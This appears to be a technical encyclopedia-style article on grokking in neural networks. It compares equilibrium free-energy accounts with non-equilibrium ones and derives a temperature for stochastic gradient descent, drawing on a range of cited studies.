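# Equilibrium and non-equilibrium accounts of sudden transitions in neural network training

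## Grokking, and what it means for a training transition to be in or out of equilibrium

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network first answers every training example correctly while doing little better than chance on examples held back for testing. Much later in training, its test accuracy climbs, often abruptly, to near 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that had to fill in missing entries of arithmetic tables. The abrupt change resembles freezing or boiling, and several groups have since tried to explain it with statistical physics. They disagree about whether the change concerns where training would eventually settle or only how long it takes to get there.

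### A run on modular addition

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it starts with no information that 5 follows 4. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

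Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then rose to near 100%. Between these two rises, the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) were in a memorizing state, a region of weight space where the network fits the training data but does badly on the test data. Afterwards they were in a generalizing state, where the network does well on both. The delay is the training time between fitting the training data and generalizing.

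The measured length of the delay depends on how its start and end are defined. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) counts from the first step with training accuracy of at least 99% to the first step with test accuracy of at least 90%. A smaller run in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), on addition modulo 17 with 158 of the 289 pairs for training, reached full training accuracy at about step 400 and 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500, a delay of some 10,100 steps. In the original and still most dramatic case, Power and colleagues' headline run fit its training data in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to generalize. Its task was division modulo 97, which is hardly a different kind of problem from modular addition for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, because the division table for non-zero numbers is a subtraction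 table modulo 96 with the entries renamed.

The network changes during the plateau in ways the test loss doesn't show. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network turns numbers into rotations around a circle at five particular frequencies, then measured how well earlier versions of the network would do using those frequencies alone. That measure began to improve after about step 1,400. The rotation mechanism was in place before the test loss suddenly dropped, around step 9,400, and what followed was mostly the removal of the memorized answers. The drop in this run was therefore a late sign of steady change, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the network stays unchanged until a lucky event.

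### The update rule and its noise

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this by repeating one small step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\big[\,g_B(\theta_k) + \lambda\,\theta_k\,\big], \qquad g_B(\theta_k) = \nabla L_{\text{data}}(\theta_k) + \xi_k .$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the list of all weights at step $k$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $g_B$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, averaged over a random minibatch of $B$ training examples. Weight decay, with strength $\lambda$, pulls every weight towards zero. The term $\xi_k$ is the minibatch noise, which is the error from using $B$ examples instead of all of them. It averages to zero, and its variance falls roughly as $1/B$.

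Nanda and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.1% per step, or to about 37% of their size in 1,000 steps. Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the gradient but not this shrinkage. The delay was several times longer than 1,000 steps.

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over all training examples at every step, which sets $\xi_k$ to zero without changing the rest of the update. The starting weights and the training set then determine the whole run. Nanda and colleagues trained this way. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) also dropped weight decay, and his two-layer networks still grokked under plain full-batch gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularization, so the need for it may depend on the set-up.

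### Equilibrium, entropy and free energy

Suppose that in place of $\xi_k$ each step received a random kick of fixed strength, the same in every direction. This is Langevin dynamics, and its long-run behaviour is known. Training forgets where it started, and the probability of finding it at a given weight setting settles to the equilibrium distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ measures the strength of the kicks and $L$ now includes the weight-decay penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$. A low temperature concentrates the probability where the loss is lowest. A high one spreads it out. For SGD, physicists usually take an effective temperature proportional to learning rate divided by batch size, but as Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out, real minibatch noise varies with direction and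 with the weights, so the formula above need not hold.

A memorizing or generalizing state is a region containing many weight settings, and its size matters as well as its loss. If region $A$ has volume $V_A$ and a roughly constant loss $L_A$, then

$$P(A) \propto V_A\, e^{-L_A/T} = e^{-F_A/T}, \qquad F_A = L_A - T S_A, \qquad S_A = \ln V_A .$$

$S_A$ is the entropy of the region and $F_A$ its free energy. Equilibrium favours the region with the lowest free energy.

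If a memorizing state has volume 1 and a generalizing state has volume 1,000, with equal loss, the odds favor generalizing by 1,000 to 1 at every positive temperature, because the loss terms cancel. *How to explain grokking* (2024) gives a similar picture, in which the weight settings with zero training loss form narrow ravines and wide valleys, and grokking is the passage to a wide valley.

If the memorizing state has a slightly lower loss, 0 against 0.01 for the generalizing state, then its free energy is 0 at any temperature, and the generalizing state's is $0.01 - 6.91\,T$.

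| Temperature | Free energy of generalizing state | Favoured state | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.059 | generalizing | 368 to 1 |
| 0.002 | −0.0038 | generalizing | 6.7 to 1 |
| 0.001 | +0.0031 | memorizing | 22 to 1 |
| 0.0005 | +0.0065 | memorizing | 485,000 to 1 |

The two states swap rank at $T = 0.01/\ln 1000 \approx 0.00145$. In this small example the odds shift fairly gradually. If the loss gap and the entropy gap were both 100 times larger, as they might be in a much larger system, the threshold would stay the same, but the shift would be, for practical purposes, a jump: the odds would be about $10^{83}$ to 1 for generalizing at $T = 0.002$ and $10^{134}$ to 1 against at $T = 0.001$.

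The example gave the memorizing state the lower loss to produce a crossing. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the generalizing state probably had the lower loss, since its mechanism used smaller weights and so incurred a smaller weight-decay penalty. A state with both lower loss and larger volume is favored at every temperature, so any change in which state is favored must come from some other variable.

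The amount of data is the obvious candidate. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) approximates the free energy for $n$ training examples as $nL + c\log n$, where $L$ is the loss and $c$, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so simple solutions with a poor fit have the lower free energy when $n$ is small, and complex solutions with a good fit have the lower free energy when $n$ is large. The paper's toy network compresses six features into two dimensions. Arranging five of the features as a pentagon gives a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7. Arranging all six as a hexagon lowers the loss to 0.048 but raises the coefficient to 8.5, so the hexagon has the lower free energy only when there is enough data.

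### Metastable states, barriers and nucleation

Physicists track a transition with an order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. For one of its models, *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses the overlap between a neuron's weights and those of the "teacher" function that generates the correct answers. For modular addition, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the network's internal activations along their five leading directions to the variance along all the others. In a first-order transition, two separate states, each with its own value of the order parameter, swap which one is more stable as a control variable such as temperature or dataset size passes a threshold.

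Supercooled water shows what can happen after the exchange. At −10 °C ice has a lower free energy than liquid water, with the regularity of the molecular arrangement as a suitable order parameter. Clean, still water can nevertheless stay liquid at that temperature for a long time. The liquid is metastable: stable against small disturbances, though not the most favoured state. To freeze, it must first form a small crystal, and a small crystal is costly because of its surface. For a spherical crystal of radius $r$ the change in free energy is

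$$\Delta F(r) = 4\pi r^2\sigma - \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3\,\Delta f ,$$

with $\sigma$ the cost per unit of surface and $\Delta f$ the gain per unit of volume. This rises to a peak at $r^* = 2\sigma/\Delta f$ and then falls. Crystals smaller than $r^*$ tend to melt again; larger ones grow. The height of the peak, $16\pi\sigma^3/3\Delta f^2$, is the barrier, and nucleation is the chance event in which a crystal gets past it. The wait for that event is random, but the freezing that follows is quick. Further cooling increases $\Delta f$ and lowers the barrier.

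A speck of dust can make the same water freeze almost at once, because the free-energy barrier to forming a crystal is lower on the dust's surface. The dust does not change the free energies of bulk ice and bulk liquid.

### Which state is favoured, and what sets the wait

As the dust illustrates, which state equilibrium favours is a separate question from how long a system takes to reach it. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) writes that "a free energy is not a rate". Discussions of grokking often treat the two questions as one, partly because the phrase "phase transition" is used for both.

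An experiment in Ersoy and Wiesner's *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) separates them. They trained a small network without nonlinearities at a fixed regularization strength, so that the favoured state was the same in every run. The network reached that state in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data) from random starting weights, but took about 5,500 from weights deliberately placed in a metastable state. The transition in their model is first-order in the equilibrium sense, with the favoured state switching from one to another as regularization changes, and it is also slow. Evidence for a first-order equilibrium transition is therefore not evidence against a noise-driven escape, and both accounts could be true of the same network.

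Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions, which are jumps in the equilibrium distribution as data accumulate, from dynamical transitions, which are sudden changes during an SGD run. They hypothesize that Bayesian transitions underlie dynamical ones. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested a more specific link, in which the transition time depends exponentially on the drop in free energy. In toy networks like those of Chen and colleagues, the sign of the fitted slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, which is weak support at best. The physics does not guarantee such a link, since barriers can differ even when the drop in free energy is the same.

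"Out of equilibrium" is also ambiguous. Supercooled water is out of equilibrium because it has not yet reached its favoured state, which is still the one with the lowest free energy. SGD may be out of equilibrium in a stronger sense. Huang and Deng describe how its uneven noise can produce a steady state in which the weights keep circulating, so that $e^{-L/T}$ gives the wrong probabilities however long training runs. Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so its temperature is zero. Free energy then reduces to loss, and the weights follow the loss gradient downhill.

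Five accounts of grokking differ on these points. Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium account describes networks after Langevin training has settled. It finds a first-order transition as dataset size, noise or network width varies, and the number of training steps is not a variable in it. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the delay to a metastable state that the network leaves only when minibatch noise carries it over a barrier. In Dong's account, a capability appears by nucleation, when all the missing parts of a circuit line up in one attempt, and the driving force is the training data instead of temperature. Zhang and colleagues, whose account *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes, compare the memorizing network to a glass. Once the loss has fallen, gradients are weak and the weights creep towards a state of higher entropy, so the delay is not a wait for any single event. The last account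 needs no noise. Training is first lazy, fitting the data with nearly fixed internal features, and slow deterministic drift then makes it rich, meaning that the features themselves change.

Bi and colleagues call the physical pictures in this literature incompatible, which seems too strong for some pairs. The equilibrium account ranks states but gives no waiting time, so it is compatible with escape, nucleation or glassy creep, each of which does give one. The explanations of the wait conflict more sharply with each other. Escape requires both noise and a barrier, but Ersoy and Wiesner themselves report that Zhang and colleagues looked for an entropy barrier and found none. Deterministic drift requires neither noise nor a barrier, and it is the only one of the five accounts that applies without modification to the full-batch runs of Gromov and of Nanda and colleagues.

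## Where a temperature for stochastic gradient descent comes from

The equilibrium account and the noise-driven escape account both assume that training noise has a temperature. Rubin and colleagues get this temperature by assuming Langevin training, where the experimenter chooses the noise. In ordinary SGD, the only randomness is the choice of examples in each minibatch, and deriving a temperature from that requires several approximations.

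### From minibatch noise to a temperature

Every training example has its own gradient. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of these gradients, which measures how much they vary in each direction. The average gradient over $B$ independently drawn examples has covariance $C/B$. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) point out in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that if a batch never contains the same example twice, the factor $1/B$ becomes roughly $1/B - 1/n$ for $n$ training examples. That factor is zero for a full batch. The correction matters for grokking, where training sets are small. With 158 training pairs, a batch of 79 has half the noise variance given by $1/B$.

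For reasonably large batches the noise is roughly Gaussian, so one step of SGD is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k) + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,C^{1/2} z_k ,$$

where $z_k$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $L$ includes the weight-decay penalty. Now measure time as $t = \eta k$, so that each step lasts $\eta$. Brownian motion $W$ builds up variance equal to the time elapsed, so it moves by $\sqrt{\eta}\,z_k$ in one step. The noise term is $\sqrt{\eta/B}\,C^{1/2}$ times that. If the steps are small, the update approximates a stochastic differential equation:

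$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/B}\;C^{1/2}\,dW .$$

Learning rate and batch size now appear only as a ratio. Sending $\eta$ to zero alone would remove the noise, so Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, shrink both together and hold the ratio fixed. (This is a formal device, since no batch has less than one example.)

Langevin dynamics obeys $d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$ and settles to $e^{-L/T}$. The two equations match if the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and at every weight setting, that is, if $C = \sigma^2 I$. Then

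$$T = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B} .$$

The formula holds only if the steps are small, the noise is constant and isotropic, and training runs long enough for the equilibrium distribution to form. If the noise variance is four times as large along one weight as along another, their temperatures differ by a factor of four, and no single $T$ describes both.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, allow the noise to differ between directions but assume that it is constant near a minimum and that the loss there is quadratic. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is proportional to $\eta/B$. This distribution describes the weights around a single minimum, so it doesn't give the relative probability of a memorizing and a generalizing state.

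### One weight in a quadratic valley

Take one weight $x$ with loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. In the steady state the variance $s^2$ no longer changes, so

$$s^2 = (1-\eta a)^2 s^2 + \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^2 = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B\,a\,(2-\eta a)} .$$

When $\eta a$ is small this is $T/a$, exactly what $e^{-L/T}$ predicts. With $a = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\eta/B = 0.01$, the temperature is 0.005 however large the batch. The true variance is not so constant:

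| Learning rate | Batch size | Variance predicted by $T/a$ | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00503 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.00526 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0100 |
| 1.9 | 190 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.005 | no steady state |

The temperature is an excellent guide in the first two rows but useless in the last two, where the weight overshoots the minimum at every step. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) likewise attributes failures of the ratio rule to large learning rates, and also to small batches.

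The average loss in the small-step case is $\tfrac{1}{2}a s^2 = T/2$, whatever the curvature. Physicists call this equipartition. A steeper valley keeps the weight closer to the bottom, but a given displacement raises the loss more, and the two effects cancel.

Curvature does affect how long the steady state takes to form. The average position is multiplied by $1-\eta a$ at each step, so the effect of the starting point fades over about $1/(\eta a)$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, that is 10 steps for $a = 1$ and 10,000 for $a = 0.001$. A real network has both steep and flat directions, and can be in equilibrium along the steep ones while still drifting along the flat ones.

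### Runs with the same ratio

If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, doubling both should leave the outcome of training unchanged. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, found this to be approximately true for a range of networks and datasets. Higher ratios also led to wider minima and better generalization. Their formula for the width assumes a particular link between the gradient noise and the curvature. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found that the formula may not hold beyond the special case considered, but that the ratio is still important.

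Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, worked out where the rule stops holding. They began with a perceptron, a model that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. It had 128 inputs, and the correct label was the sign of one of them. Training ran until the model had classified every example correctly by a margin $\kappa$. Minibatch noise makes the 127 irrelevant weights grow to a size proportional to $\eta/B$. The relevant weight must grow large enough to outweigh them even on examples close to the boundary, and its final size is about $(\eta/B)\,n^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ is larger when more of the data lie near the boundary.

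This rule holds while noise dominates. If $\eta/B$ is well below the margin $\kappa$, the irrelevant weights are too small to matter and SGD behaves like ordinary gradient descent. The rule also fails for large batches. The first step moves the relevant weight by an amount of order $\eta$, which is larger than $(\eta/B)\,n^{\gamma}$ once $B$ exceeds about $n^{\gamma}$. Beyond that critical batch size, the final weights depend on $\eta$ alone. For 8,192 examples and $\gamma = 1/2$, one of the cases they studied, the critical batch size is around 90, up to a constant factor.

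The same three regimes appeared in a network with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and in a convolutional network that separated pictures of animals from other pictures. For the digits, the critical batch size grew as $n^{0.2}$ with a small margin and as $n^{0.4}$ with a large one.

This is the best evidence that $\eta/B$ controls training, but it does not show that training reaches equilibrium. Sclocchi and Wyart write that their temperature "is not a thermodynamic quantity", because training generally ends before reaching thermal equilibrium. Their runs stopped when the training loss reached zero, which is roughly when the delay in a grokking run begins, and their analysis left out weight decay.

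Park and colleagues also drew a phase diagram for small networks trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The final loss rose sharply near $\eta/B = 1$, and they interpret the region above this value as a high-temperature phase. They varied only the learning rate and kept the batch size at 4, so some of the rise could come from the ordinary instability described in the table's last row.

### Looking for a thermal steady state

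Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested the equilibrium claim more directly. They trained convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates, keeping the batch size at 128 and the overall length of the weights fixed. Over the last stretch of each run, they measured the average loss $U$ and estimated the entropy $S$ of the weights from the distances between 1,000 snapshots. They defined the temperature as the slope $dU/dS$ and checked whether it rose steadily with the learning rate, which would mean that each run had the lowest $U - TS$ at its own temperature.

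In a small network that could not fit all its training data, loss and entropy both rose with the learning rate, and the slope of one against the other kept increasing. The test is fairly mild. The slope is positive simply because both quantities rose, so the main finding is its increase.

A network eight times as wide, which could fit all the training data, behaved the same way at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates it never settled. Loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature measured along the run decayed towards zero. According to Sadrtdinov and colleagues, this happens because when a network can fit every example, each example's gradient vanishes at the minimum, so minibatch sampling adds no noise there.

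A memorizing network has also fitted every training example, so its $\sigma^2$ may be very small and its temperature far below an estimate from $\eta/B$ alone. Weight decay probably keeps $\sigma^2$ above zero. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the data gradients must balance weight decay's pull on the weights towards zero, so they don't all vanish.

The same four researchers and two colleagues also studied how weight decay affects scale-invariant networks, whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length. Normalization layers, which are standard in modern networks, have this effect on the weights before them. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, showed that with isotropic noise such networks settle to $e^{-L/T}$ and obey the ideal gas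 law $pV = RT$. Weight decay plays the part of pressure, half the squared length of the weight vector is the volume, and $R = (d-1)/2$ for $d$ weights. For ordinary training at a fixed learning rate, the temperature is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma_B^2}{2(d-1)}}, \qquad \sigma_B^2 \propto \frac{1}{B} .$$

Quadrupling the batch size halves this temperature, whereas a temperature proportional to $\eta/B$ would fall to a quarter. Weight decay now raises the temperature because it shortens the weight vectors, and shorter vectors turn further with each step.

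They checked one consequence in a narrow ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 43,692 weights:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial \log\lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2} .$$

The two sides agreed to about 3%, but most of this agreement does not depend on the distribution being thermal. The entropy is the sum of a term for the direction of the weights and a term $(d-1)\log r$ for their length $r$. Since $r$ scales as $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, the length term accounts for all of $(d-1)/2$. The direction term cancels if it depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$, which scale invariance guarantees in any steady state, thermal or not. The match is therefore good evidence that these networks had settled, but weak evidence that they had settled to $e^{-L/T}$. The authors expect real networks to follow a different, unknown energy function in place of the loss, because real noise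 is uneven.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, picture a language model's loss as a river valley. The weights bounce quickly between the steep sides and drift slowly along the bottom. If the bouncing is in equilibrium, it should raise the loss in proportion to the learning rate. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million weights) for 10,000 steps and varied only the final learning rate, $\eta$. Except at the lowest rates, the validation loss followed $3.145 + 110\,\eta$, so a final rate of 0.0006 added 0.066 to the loss. The slope implies about 5 million steep directions, equal to about 4% of the number of weights. At very low final rates the loss rose again, which they attribute to cooling too fast for the bouncing to stay in equilibrium.

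Their theory also covers a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In this case the added loss is proportional to $\eta\sigma_g$, not $\eta\sigma_g^2$, where $\sigma_g$ is the noise in the minibatch gradient. Since $\sigma_g$ falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$, the temperature should scale as $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. Many grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW, and an experiment that holds $\eta/B$ fixed under AdamW may not hold the temperature fixed.

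All three studies kept the batch size $B$ constant, so they support the dependence on learning rate but don't test the dependence on $B$. The evidence for that dependence comes from the earlier work on equal ratios.

### How long settling takes

In the quadratic example, a direction where the data add no curvature to the loss has only the curvature $\lambda$ from weight decay, so the influence of the starting point decays over $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. This gives a first estimate of the time to reach equilibrium, which is infinite without weight decay. But it only covers settling within a single valley. To reach the equilibrium distribution over the whole landscape, training must also cross between valleys often enough to visit each in the right proportion, and the classical bound on the time this takes is $e^{O(1/\eta)}$.

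Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, noticed that normalized networks seem to settle much sooner than this bound allows. Their fast equilibrium conjecture is that the network's outputs reach a steady distribution in a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Part of the reason is a feedback on the length $r$ of the weight vector. Noise lengthens it, weight decay shortens it, and the quantity $\gamma = r^4/\eta^2$ obeys

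$$\frac{d\gamma}{dk} = -4\eta\lambda\,\gamma + 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma ,$$

where $k$ counts steps and $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total noise variance for a weight vector of length 1. If that variance is steady, $\gamma$ approaches its final value at a rate set only by $\eta\lambda$.

The conjecture concerns the network's outputs because the weights had clearly not settled into a stationary distribution. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs, Li, Lyu and Arora found that the distance between two snapshots of the weights kept growing with the time between them. If the weights had settled, that distance would have leveled off.

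Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, proved a version of the conjecture that removes the apparent conflict with the exponential bound. For small $\eta\lambda$, training from almost any start settles in roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, but only within the basin where it began. With probability close to 1 it then stays there for an exponentially long time, so the apparent equilibrium seen in practice is local to that basin.

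They illustrated this with a network of 1,786 weights trained on 1,280 digit images, running SGD 15 times from each of two starting points. With $\eta = \lambda = 1/32$, the time $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 1,024 steps. After 800,000 steps, the spread within each group had stabilized, but runs from different starting points were still much further apart than runs from the same one. This distance may exaggerate how different the networks are, since relabelling a network's neurons moves its weights a long way without changing what it computes.

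With Nanda and colleagues' settings, the estimated settling time $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 1,000 steps, and their network generalized at around step 10,000. Their run was full-batch, but a minibatch run with the same settings and delay would have had about ten settling times before generalizing. If the estimate carries over to AdamW, that is enough to reach a local equilibrium inside a memorizing basin.

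For normalized networks, the time to reach equilibrium between memorizing and generalizing basins is of order $e^{c/\sqrt{\eta\lambda}}$, where $c$ depends on the loss landscape and the noise. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, $c = 1$ gives about $5 \times 10^{13}$ steps, far beyond any run, while $c = 0.3$ gives about 13,000, close to the observed delay. Settling theory alone therefore can't determine whether a run of this length reaches full equilibrium, because that depends on how high the barrier between the basins is, or whether there is one at all.

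## Grokking as an equilibrium phase transition

It is unclear whether ordinary training ever reaches equilibrium between a memorizing and a generalizing state. Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by using Langevin training, whose equilibrium is known, and found a first-order transition in both tasks they studied. Their theory is unusually exact for this literature, and they checked it against networks trained on one of the two tasks.

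### Langevin training as Bayesian inference

Take half the summed squared error as the loss, and let the Langevin noise have temperature $\sigma^2$. With weight decay $\lambda$, training settles to

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda|\theta|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2\Big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_\mu)$ is the network's output for training input $x_\mu$ and $y_\mu$ is the correct answer. This is also Bayes' rule. The first factor is a prior belief that each weight is a Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The second is the likelihood of the answers if each one carries Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A fully trained Langevin network is therefore a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, and the training temperature is the same number as the assumed noise in the data.

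When Rubin and colleagues vary $\sigma^2$, they adjust the weight decay to keep the prior the same. Lowering the noise then gives each example more weight relative to the prior, much as adding data would. With plenty of data, $n$ and $\sigma^2$ matter only through the ratio $n/\sigma^2$. Lowering the learning rate in an ordinary run without changing the weight decay is a different experiment, because nothing keeps the prior fixed.

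### The action of one neuron

In the first task a "student" network learns from a "teacher" function. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ random Gaussian numbers, and the teacher looks at it along a single direction $w^*$ of length 1. With $z = w^*\cdot x$, the correct answer is

$$y = z + \epsilon\,(z^3 - 3z), \qquad \epsilon = -0.3 .$$

The student has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. Neuron $i$ computes an S-shaped function of $w_i\cdot x$, and the student's output is a weighted sum of these values.

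With 700 neurons and 150 inputs this network has over 100,000 weights, too many to treat directly. In the limit that Rubin and colleagues consider, of wide networks with small output weights, each neuron responds only to the average error of the whole network. All the neurons then follow the same probability distribution, independently of each other. Physicists call the negative logarithm of such a probability the action. Here it depends on one number, the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ between a neuron's weights and the teacher's direction:

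$$S(\Phi) = d\left[\frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\Big(b_1 - \frac{2b_3\Phi^2}{D}\Big)^2\right], \qquad D = 1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2 .$$

The first term is the cost that the prior, with width $\sigma_w$, puts on a large overlap. The second is the reward for reducing the network's error. The numbers $b_1$ and $b_3$ measure how much of the teacher's linear and cubic parts the network as a whole still gets wrong. The strength of the reward is the effective interaction

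$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N},$$

in which $\sigma_a^2/N$ is the prior variance of an output weight. More data raises $u$, while more noise or more neurons lowers it.

Since $\epsilon$ is negative, $b_3$ is also negative until the network learns the cubic part. The bracket then grows with $\Phi$, so the benefit of alignment grows disproportionately with its strength. The action can therefore have a separate minimum far from zero, with a hump in between. For small $u$, the action is lowest at $\Phi = 0$. At a critical $u$ of about 30.2, two other minima, near $\Phi = \pm 1$, become equally low.

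The factor $d$ in front makes the change sharp. Suppose the expression in brackets is 0.05 higher at an aligned minimum than at zero. Aligned neurons are then rarer by a factor of about 1,800 if $d = 150$, but only about 2 if $d = 15$.

### Droplets

If the errors $b_1$ and $b_3$ were fixed, all the neurons would align together as soon as $u$ passed its critical value. But these errors depend on the neurons. Once a few neurons have aligned, the network fits more of the cubic part, and the benefit of aligning the others shrinks. The share of aligned neurons therefore adjusts to keep the minima equally deep over a range of $u$.

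Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour under compression. The pressure rises until droplets of liquid become as stable as the vapour. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and droplets would no longer be favourable, so the two coexist, with more liquid the smaller the volume. In the network, an aligned neuron is a droplet and the remaining error is the pressure. (The comparison leaves out space, since the neurons have no positions and a droplet has no surface.)

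As the amount of data increases, the settled network passes through three phases. In the first, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. Some feature learning occurs even here, because the fluctuations stretch towards the teacher's direction, but this phase connects smoothly to the lazy behaviour of an infinitely wide network. In the second, mixed phase, only some neurons have specialized, with overlaps near $\pm 1$. Rubin and colleagues identify the start of this phase with the beginning of grokking. In the third, every neuron has specialized.

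### The test on trained networks

They trained 200 networks with $N = 700$, $n = 3{,}000$ and $d = 150$, spread over 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs each. The cubic part of the teacher began to appear in the networks' output once the noise variance fell below about 0.18. For these settings $u$ is about $0.98/\sigma^4$, which equals 30.2 at $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, so the change came where the theory predicts. However, the noise levels they list are 0.05 apart, so results from the trained networks alone can only locate the change between 0.15 and 0.20.

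The distribution of overlaps is a more demanding check. The 200 networks contain 140,000 neurons, enough to estimate the action directly, even at rare values of the overlap. The estimate matched the formula well on both sides of the transition. Scaling up the whole model improved the match and sharpened the transition, as expected of a phase transition in finite-size tests.

The specialized networks also needed only 3,000 examples with 150 inputs. An infinitely wide network would need about half a million to pick out the right cubic function, because it treats all cubic functions of the input alike. The specialized networks' neurons learned the teacher's direction from the easier linear part and reused it for the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues argue analytically that this advantage grows with the size of the problem, but they have not proved it.

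In this model, less noise favours feature learning, and halving the noise variance quadruples $u$. Specialized neurons fit the teacher better but occupy a small part of weight space. Like ice, they have low energy and low entropy, so they are stable only at a low enough temperature. In the wide-valley picture of grokking, the generalizing state has the larger entropy, so cooling cannot favour it. Both are equilibrium pictures, but they predict opposite effects of temperature.

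There is also a tension with accounts in which noise helps a network escape a memorizing state, since in those accounts noise should shorten the delay before generalization. Noise could both speed up a transition and make its end state less favourable. In that case there should be a noise level above which the network never generalizes, however long it trains.

### Modular addition

The second task is addition modulo a prime $P$, with the network that Gromov used: one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. Here the useful features are waves. A neuron can give its weights a regular oscillation across the $P$ possible numbers, and the order parameter $\Phi$ is the squared strength of one such frequency. By the symmetry of the task, all the non-zero frequencies have the same action:

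$$S(\Phi) = P\left[\Phi - u\,a^2\,\Phi^2 + \tfrac{g}{3}\,\Phi^3\right], \qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

The number $a$ is the fraction of the correct answer still missing from the network's average output, and it starts at 1. The last term comes from a penalty of strength $g$ that Rubin and colleagues added on large weights. Without it, the action would keep decreasing as $\Phi$ grew. They chose a form of the penalty that keeps the frequencies separate, and report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one.

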